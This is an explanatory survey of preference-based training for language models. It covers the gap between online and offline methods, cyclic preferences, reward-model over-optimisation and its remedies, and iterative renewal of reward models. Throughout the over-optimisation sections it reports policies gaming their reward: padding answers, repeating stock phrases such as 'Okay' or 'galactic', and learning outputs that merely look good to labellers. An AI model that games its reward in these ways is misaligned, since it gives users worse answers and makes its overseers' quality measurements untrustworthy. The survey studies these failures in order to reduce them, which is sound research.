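*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled comparison of online and offline training at Google DeepMind. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, labelled pairs of outputs from four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Offline training used these pairs directly. Online training fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs and used it to rank outputs that the model being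 trained generated along the way. Both used IPO, a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between preferred and rejected outputs, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons. The best online policy beat the best offline one on all four datasets, by a wider margin on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so better tuning doesn't explain the difference.

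They then tested several explanations. To see whether the wider range of outputs in online training mattered, they saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them, and used them as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, but the shuffled pairs helped little, except on Chatbot Arena. To see whether the offline outputs were too poor, they trained offline on pairs written by the finished online policy. That policy was far better than the starting model, but training on its pairs barely improved on the starting model.

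Offline training worked better when at least one output in each pair came from the starting model. This suggests that a model learns little from DPO-style losses when they compare outputs it would rarely write. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the outputs did not have to come from the very latest version of the model. This should reassure developers who sample in large batches between rounds.

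The result depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with fine-tuning on the better of two outputs, which is RAFT with n = 2, the shuffled data did about as well as online training. For RAFT, training on the right outputs seems to be enough, and their order matters much less. Increasing the policy's size to as many as 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training but did not close it.

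**Coverage and the KL penalty.** *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap to outputs that the offline data never include. Suppose the starting model writes message A or message B to the landlord, each half of the time, and never writes message C, which is abusive. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy that writes A 80% of the time and B 20% therefore gets the same loss as one that writes A 40%, B 10% and C 50% of the time, because A is four times as likely as B in both. The second policy's KL divergence from the starting model is infinite, because the starting model never writes C, but the loss doesn't reflect this because no pair in the dataset includes C. Online training would sample C from that policy half of the time and penalise it heavily.

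Song and colleagues proved that such failures remain possible even when DPO has learned nearly correct rewards for the outputs in its data. DPO is guaranteed to avoid them only if the starting model covers every output that any candidate policy might produce. Online training needs this coverage only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting model, provided the reward model's scores are bounded.

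HyPO adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the model, which need no ranking. In tests on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from DPO's 44% to 51% and reduced the divergence from the starting model from 69 to 49 nats. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 42% to 46%. Fresh samples can therefore help even when nobody judges their quality. However, HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's in earlier work, so the penalty probably accounts for only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

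In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that online and offline training end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum. They also proved that a simplified form of SPIN makes the same updates, on average, as supervised fine-tuning, which supports the view that SPIN's gains came from better imitation.

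Their experiment kept online and offline training as similar as possible. They trained models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO with the same settings for both. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human comparisons, and paired the top summary with the bottom one. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 prompts. The online version beat the offline one by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap hardly changed as the researchers reduced the number of human comparisons. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, again without new human data.

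Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn the task from fewer examples than a policy can. Online training then has to search only among policies that do well under some simple reward. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as larger ones. They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage where judging is as hard as writing. It gained only about one point on two-word summaries, and nothing when the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary, a score that a reward model can hardly predict without knowing that summary.

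These two tests are consistent with the explanation but don't rule out others. Two-word summaries leave little room for selection, and a reward that is hard to learn produces an inaccurate judge. Best-of-n should therefore yield small gains in both cases, whether or not judging is easier than writing.

The three groups disagree about what causes the gap. Tang and colleagues attribute it to on-policy sampling itself. Swamy and colleagues reply that on-policy samples cannot contain new information when an old reward model labels them, and that nearly tripling the number of prompts with such samples brought almost no improvement. They agree with Song and colleagues that the KL penalty contributes, but note that their own online and offline runs used the same form of penalty and still differed.

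One of their results suggests a simpler account, in which a round of DPO seems to work well when the pairs resemble what the model currently writes, and the pairs become less useful as the model changes. When they replaced the human comparisons with pairs that the starting model had written and GPT-4o had labelled, online training from the starting model did no better than offline DPO. A second round, on outputs from the DPO-trained model, still brought an improvement. This agrees with what Tang and colleagues found about pairs close to the starting model. A second pass of offline DPO on the old pairs did not catch up with a single online round.

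### When preferences go round in a circle

Everything so far assumes that each output has a single score, and that judges tend to prefer the output with the higher one. Sometimes no such scores exist. Suppose there are three messages to the landlord, one brief, one friendly and one detailed, and three equally large groups of judges:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
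| 1 | Brief | Friendly | Detailed |
| 2 | Friendly | Detailed | Brief |
| 3 | Detailed | Brief | Friendly |

Two-thirds of the judges prefer the brief message to the friendly one, two-thirds prefer the friendly message to the detailed one, and two-thirds prefer the detailed message to the brief one. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because the brief message would need a higher score than itself.

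*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses this case to compare training methods. A reward model still produces scores, but they depend on which pairs the developers collected. If nobody compared brief with detailed, the Bradley-Terry model puts brief first and predicts that 80% of judges would prefer it to detailed, when only a third would. Which message ranks first changes with which pair is missing. If all the pairs are equally common, the three scores are equal and training changes nothing.

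A cycle also means that a high win rate against the previous model, a common measure of progress in iterated training, is not enough to show improvement. Suppose that each round moves the model to whatever beats its previous version. A model that writes brief messages will switch to detailed ones, then to friendly ones, and after three rounds back to brief ones, even though each version wins two-thirds of comparisons against the one before.

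Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, replaces the score with a game between two policies. Each is trained to write outputs that judges prefer to the other's. At the Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing, so no other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half of the time. In the example, that policy writes each message a third of the time. If the groups instead make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the judges, it writes the brief message 50% of the time, the friendly one 20% and the detailed one 30%. The solution no longer depends on which pairs the developers collected, but its randomness is a drawback where users need consistent answers.

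In the Stackelberg method, a leader writes an answer, then a follower sees it and tries to write one that judges prefer. The leader's best choice is the answer that keeps the most support against its strongest rival. With groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, this is always the brief message, which 40% of judges prefer even to its strongest rival, the detailed one. One language model can play both roles, since the follower's prompt only adds the first answer and a request to improve it.

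Followers are useful when a user can ask for another attempt. Suppose the groups are equal and the user wants the brief message. Two independent samples from the Nash policy include it 56% of the time, and three include it 70% of the time. A leader's answer and one revision include it 67% of the time, and adding a second revision raises this to 100% because it always completes the cycle.

Pásztor and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with each method and compared the answers using a preference model fitted to human ratings. The Nash policy's answers won 61% of comparisons with those of a reward-based method. The Stackelberg leader tied with the Nash policy, and the follower's revisions beat the Nash policy's answers 59% of the time. A second attempt alone did not produce this advantage, since the Nash model's revisions of its own answers won only 49% of the time. The same preference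 model had guided training, so the results show that the game-based methods score better with that model, but people might not prefer their answers. It is also unclear from these results how much of the advantage came from cycles.

In a larger test with a different judge, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length. The rate rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. A DPO model built from the same starting point, using outputs and feedback from frontier models, reached 33%. But the DPO model followed precise instructions more accurately, scoring 75% against 72% for the leader and 62% for the follower. Much of the follower's weakness predated this training, since the starting model's accuracy fell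 from 67% to 60% when its prompt asked it to improve an earlier answer.

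## Over-optimising a fixed reward model

The calculations for repeated rounds took the reward as given. In practice the reward usually comes from a reward model, and optimising against that model amplifies its mistakes as well as what it has learned correctly. Researchers often cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

The reward model makes more mistakes as the policy's outputs move away from those it was trained on. Even among familiar outputs, picking the highest-scoring one favours outputs that the reward model overrates.

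The reward model's score is the proxy reward. It stands in for the gold reward, a better measure of quality such as the judgement of careful people. Over-optimisation raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls.

### Selecting for mistakes

Suppose the policy writes four messages to the landlord, and the reward model gives each a score equal to its true quality plus an error.

| Message | True quality | Error | Score |
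|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.3 | +0.9 | 1.2 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 |

The errors average zero, but C wins because its error is the largest. The developer expects a quality of 1.2 and gets 0.3.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general rule for this effect. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, an output with score s has an expected quality of

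s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the two variances are equal, half of any score is quality and half is error. In standard deviations of quality, the best of 16 outputs then has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between score and quality grows with more selection, but quality keeps rising. Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain a fall in quality.

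### Rare, large errors

A few very large errors in a reward model can make quality fall. Suppose the model scores every output correctly, except that one in 1,000 contains an odd phrase and gets a score of 10 whatever its quality. If the samples include such an output, it ranks first even though its quality is only average.

| Samples (n) | Chance of an overrated output among them | Average quality of the winner |
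|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.20 |
| 130 | 12% | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.02 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that much depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. As t grows, the chance of an error above t falls exponentially or faster in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

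If the errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty may give no protection. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that errors above 10,000 occur once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs once in 2,000 attempts raises its average score by more than 5. Its divergence from the reference model is only about 0.01 nats, because it hardly changes the other 1,999 outputs. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 5 would require a divergence of 12.5 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed error there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score, a divergence close to zero, and outputs no better than the reference model's.

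They also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the quality of the ideal policy without limit.

The independence condition is demanding. In an example from the same paper, quality is normally distributed and the reward model is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average. For middling outputs, those within one standard deviation, its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but almost all the highest-scoring outputs are middling, because very large errors are more common than equally high quality.

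To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would make a policy diverge from the original model by 13 nats, while raising its average score by about 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, but the results suggest light tails. Kwa and colleagues therefore think that the declines other researchers have measured occur because the reward model's error depends on the output's quality. The features that a reward model overrates may be ones that make an output worse.

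### A large reward model in place of people

Tracking the decline with human judges would require many judgements at many stages of training. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the judge. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold model's score throughout.

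The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold reward, R:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. A larger b means an earlier and lower peak.

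For best-of-n, the slope of R is a − 2b·d, so R peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and R is 1.25. Solving ln n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n of about 1,400. The whole gain would disappear at d = 5, but that would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so in this example best-of-n becomes impractical long before it does serious harm.

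For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, which reaches zero at d = e^(a/b − 1), where R = b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, also invented, R peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5, or 20 nats. R falls back to zero at d = 12.2, or 148 nats, which a policy can reach by training for longer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula cannot be right for very small d, where it implies an infinite slope.

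The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They found no comparably good formula for the proxy scores.

Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. The coefficient b fell smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, as the proxy's parameter count grew. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted proxies of every size. In the best-of-n example, halving b to 0.1 would double both the distance to the peak and its height. Gao and colleagues think b mostly reflects the reward model's failures on unfamiliar outputs.

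More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A single pass over four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but four passes over the same comparisons brought none. A 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it did not over-optimise sooner, as the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

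PPO diverged much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. A developer cannot take a safe number of nats from one method and apply it to the other.

### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. For normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, they proved that the gain over the initial policy is at most

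σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, this is the earlier rule that a gain of d standard deviations costs d²/2 nats. The other term is a limit set by the data, because M comparisons contain only so much information about which outputs are good. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of additional divergence.

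Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, and slightly better in some runs with noisy labels, so the exact form remains uncertain. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80% and 57%, so the returns to more comparisons clearly diminish fast. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling them again would add less than 3%.

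The proof assumes developers choose the pairs without knowing which outputs are good. It does not cover the comparisons they can collect on a policy's latest outputs when they run several rounds. The experiment selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC, with seven values of β for each. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

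Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With weak KL constraints, policies often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that either formula is correct.

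The likely cause is that DPO's comparisons leave most possible outputs unconstrained, as in the earlier example of the abusive message C. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training drifts towards such outputs in a toy problem with one recorded preference between two sequences. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Among models of the same size, the usual training statistics, such as the loss and the share of correctly ranked pairs, did not predict the win rate.

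### Length

The best-documented exploit is writing longer answers. In typical comparison data, longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, so the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where the extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues saw trained policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

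*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of over-optimisation. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model named the right one, then added ten more sentences, most of which repeated that the airport was a major hub or a popular destination.

Smaller models rely more on response length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much length alone could explain of the reward implied by a DPO policy's probabilities. It explained a much larger share for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and a larger share under tight KL constraints. They hypothesise that a model learns the simplest feature available when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model.

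Adding a length penalty to DPO did not solve the problem. Win rates still rose and then fell, possibly more sharply than before. A policy can still exploit features other than length.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping training early would. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

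Early stopping takes little extra effort, but developers need to know when the model's quality peaks. The proxy reward keeps rising after that point, so they need to measure quality independently at intervals during training.

A penalty strong enough to prevent the decline can also mean losing much of the gain. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues had to set the penalty coefficient to 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, which left the policy noticeably worse than it could have been.

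### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues got better results by combining five reward models. They trained all five on the same data but varied the output layer's random starting values and the order of the examples. This is meant to make the models make different mistakes, so that when one overrates an output, the others give it ordinary scores.

Suppose five reward models score a message at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.5, and all five give a second message 1.2. The first message has the higher average, 1.5, because of one extreme score. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, so it ranks the second message higher, by 1.2 to 0.9. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the first message drops to about 1.0, while the second stays at 1.2.

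The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, for the main results, 44-million-parameter proxies. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. Neither cautious method over-optimised, but simple averaging did when the labels were noisy.

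Under PPO, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large.

The improvements look smaller when measured as win rates. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the uncertainty-weighted ensemble's outputs above those of single reward models 58% of the time under best-of-n and 63% under PPO.

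An ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its members make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members were pre-trained separately than when they differed only in their fine-tuning runs. Even then, some exploits survived because every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding members removes independent errors, but that the policy converges on whatever bias the members share.

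This makes the 75% figure optimistic for real preference data. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which doesn't bias reward models in any particular direction. Human judges have consistent tastes, such as a preference for longer answers, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn them. The Seattle answers may show the same weakness. The policies trained with the two cautious ensemble methods avoided the worst of the repetition, but both got the airport's location wrong. It is about 14 miles south of the city, but one policy placed it 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east.

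### Penalties that change during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for finding and penalising exploits during training. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs, looks for suspicious habits among those that the reward model scores highly, and describes at most one new habit to penalise. A second, smaller model checks every output for the habits on the list, and the output loses 0.5 points of reward for each one found. A habit comes off the list when it stops appearing.

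The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on story writing. With the reward model alone, the score on a counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training, while the proxy reward kept rising. With penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. On a writing benchmark, the score fell from 58.9 to 56.0 without penalties and from 62.1 to 60.8 with them. The penalties raised the peak and reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

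Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies ended up beginning with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. An occasional "Okay" does no harm, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that most other replies start the same way.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to the original set of about 30,000. Each new pair contrasted a good reply with one showing the habits they had found. Accuracy on test data barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. Training against the new reward model produced the same rise and fall, mostly because the policy learned new habits that exploited it.

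One weakness of the main counselling result is that the same language model wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark. The penalised policy was still well ahead when two other models graded it, so this overlap probably does not explain the improvement. A more basic limit is that the method can only respond to habits that have already appeared and that a language model can recognise as bad.

### What a simulated judge can show about people

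These measurements required simulation, since nobody could pay people to judge 60,000 answers to each prompt. Gao's gold model was perfectly consistent and its labels contained no mistakes, but optimising against a reward model trained on those labels still went wrong. Coste and colleagues found the same pattern with open models and a different gold model. Human judges are less consistent, so there is little reason to expect reward models trained on their labels to avoid the problem.

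The location of the peak is much less certain. A gold model is also a neural network trained on preferences, and it may share some of the proxy's errors. A policy that exploits a shared error raises both scores, so the gold score can keep rising after people would have noticed a decline in quality.

One of Gao's examples shows this, using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer that scored highest on the proxy was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Among 30,000 samples, it was a sentence about potholes and the damage they cause to vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

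Gao and colleagues note that their design also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. Labellers may choose an answer that only appears good, and a policy can learn to produce such answers. Both gaps suggest that real over-optimisation starts earlier than the simulated curves indicate. Rafailov and colleagues relied on GPT-4, and Baldo and colleagues on benchmarks, so their results do not locate the peak for human judges either. Finding it would take human comparisons at several stages of a training run, an expense the simulation was designed to avoid.

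## Renewing the reward model with fresh human preferences

Human comparisons made during a training run can show when quality peaks and can also be used to correct the reward model. The standard remedy for over-optimisation is to collect preferences on the policy's newest outputs, retrain the reward model on them, and optimise again.

The remedy works because optimisation makes the reward model's mistakes common enough for labellers to see. In the earlier example, an odd phrase appears in one output in 1,000 and always earns a score of 10. Among 1,000 pairs of outputs from the original model, only about two have the phrase in just one output, which is too few to learn from. Best-of-1,000 selection puts the phrase in about 63% of outputs. About 470 of 1,000 new pairs then have it in just one output, and labellers will usually prefer the other. If every output contained the phrase, though,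 new comparisons would give no information about it. Comparing outputs from several versions of a model therefore helps.

### Comparisons throughout training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes three processes that ran at the same time. An agent acted in a simulated world and learned to maximise the reward predicted by a reward model. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. The reward model learned from all the comparisons made so far.

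With this method, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The data ceiling did not apply because nobody had demonstrated the movement, and people have no natural way to demonstrate anything with a body so unlike their own. However, the evidence is a video, and the researchers made the comparisons themselves. A backflip is also easy to recognise in a short clip, unlike most things people ask of language models.

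The researchers also tried tasks with known scores, which they hid from the agent. On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback beat the ordinary method because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

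They then collected comparisons only at the start of training. A program labelled these using the true score, so human error could not explain why the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to behaviour that maximising the true reward would not have produced.

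In the main experiments, the rate of new comparisons was inversely proportional to elapsed training time, so each doubling of training time added about the same number of comparisons. This schedule gave the agent a reasonable reward model early on, and later comparisons still corrected it.

### Weekly renewal for language models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic renewed the reward model with fresh human preferences while training a 52-billion-parameter language model. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn.

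Bai and colleagues first checked how far they could trust a fixed reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one. The two models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The researchers thought the cause was a lack of comparisons between very good replies. They therefore had crowdworkers compare the latest policy's replies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy.

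The team repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. They already had 44,000 comparisons of replies from the original model and 52,000 of replies that an early reward model had selected, usually from 16 samples. Preference training tends to make a model's outputs less varied, so the team deployed several versions of the model to crowdworkers at once.

A controlled test compared two policies, each trained with about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and the same settings. One used only comparisons of the original model's replies, and the other used equal parts of all three sets. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the benefit did not come from having more data. The test does not fully separate the effect of fresh outputs from that of better labels, because Bai and colleagues suspected that the quality of their crowdworkers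 had improved during the project.

Crowdworkers also preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Anthropic had hired the writers to produce high-quality conversations, which makes them a tougher comparison than the Reddit posters in OpenAI's summarisation study. Bai and colleagues cautioned that the result may not carry over to real tasks. The people whose choices had trained the model were also crowdworkers.

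Even after renewal, the reward model's predictions did not match crowdworkers' preferences between versions. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 74% for the original model's replies, 70% for the selected replies and 67% for replies from the newest policies. It had trained on all three kinds, so the decline suggests that better replies are harder to tell apart.

Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for *Llama 2*, more than 1.4 million in total. The team warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if the chat model changes but the comparisons still come from older versions. The chat model's own training data caused a similar problem. The third version was trained only on the best outputs of the second, and became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta trained later versions on the best outputs of all earlier ones and reported a considerable improvement, without giving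 figures.

### Which data, which reward model and which starting policy

Anthropic pooled its comparisons and trained a new policy each week, but did not test the alternatives. Wolf and colleagues tested them in a simulation where a gold model replaced human labellers. They compared several options for each of the three choices their algorithm adds to the basic loop: how to combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, how to combine the new reward model with earlier ones, and which policy to start from. Each new reward model starts from the same initial checkpoint.

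| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling was best, and sampling slightly beat the latest round only |
| Reward | Latest model; average or lowest score of all models; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | SFT model; latest policy; a point between the latest policy and its own starting point | The SFT model was the most reliable |

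The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each of the four rounds, Wolf and colleagues added comparisons for 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except the one that restarted from the SFT model with only the latest comparisons and the latest reward model, for which they had four.

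In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold reward even at that distance, whichever comparisons they used. Pooling the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, and its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

Fresh comparisons seem to help even when each reward model is trained on no more of them than before. Runs that used only the latest round had 1,000 comparisons for each reward model, the same as in the first round, and avoided the collapse. Pooling the rounds worked better still, but this may be because it provided 4,000 comparisons by the end. No run collected all 4,000 at the start, which would have shown how much the timing mattered. The first round may also have been unusually weak, since 1,000 comparisons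 is below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found with different models and data.

Larger reward models did better throughout. Increasing their size from 70 million to 160 million parameters helped most when the policy optimised the average or lowest score of several reward models. By the fourth round, both methods performed almost as well as pooling the data. But they require every old reward model to score every output, while pooling adds compute only to reward-model training.

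Gains became smaller after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four under every configuration. Average scores also did not reflect some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that the mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round, though most sharply in the first.

Such a loop is not guaranteed to converge to a stable reward model. A reward model is stable if the policy optimised against it produces outputs whose labels would train the same reward model again. An existing theorem about models that change their own future data guarantees steady convergence to a stable model under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this condition, because a slightly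 different reward can lead to a very different policy.

### Restarting and continuing

Restarting from the SFT model discards the previous round's policy training, but it also removes any undesirable behaviour the policy had learned. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models had been trained on newer outputs. Its outputs had also become less varied, which left fewer distinct outputs to select from.

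A compromise is to start each round between two earlier models:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous trained policy

The formula averages the models' weights, and η is a number between 0 and 1. With η = 1, training simply continues. Smaller values keep only part of each round's change. This method improved steadily from round to round, especially with the larger reward model, but did not match restarting within four rounds. It also did not recover the runs that had over-optimised most.

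Iterative DPO can carry errors forward in a similar way. When the latest policy serves as the next reference model, any bias it picked up from noisy preferences becomes part of the next training objective (*TPMM-DPO*, 2026).

A larger simulation from Google DeepMind favours continuing to train the same models over restarting them. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy, using a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of human labellers. One method restarted both the policy and its reward model after every 25,600 comparisons and retrained them on all the data. Another kept the same two models and updated both after every 64 comparisons. The team's best algorithm added a way of choosing pairs about which the reward model was uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, its policy matched one trained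 offline on 200,000.

With earlier methods of this kind, models improved for a while and then collapsed as training continued. In the basic method, an output's training signal is the predicted probability that it beats the other output, minus one half. If that probability is 70%, the better output gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number to both signals. Adding 0.02, for example, changes them to +0.22 and −0.18. This prevented the collapse and worked better than lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier policy.

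The two simulations may disagree because they continue from policies in very different states. Wolf's policy took 6,000 steps against one reward model before any new comparisons arrived, which was long enough to over-optimise. In the DeepMind experiment, the reward model changed after every 64 comparisons, so the policy had little time to exploit any one mistake. The danger probably comes from continuing from a policy that has already over-optimised. No experiment here tests that explanation directly, and the models also differed greatly in size.

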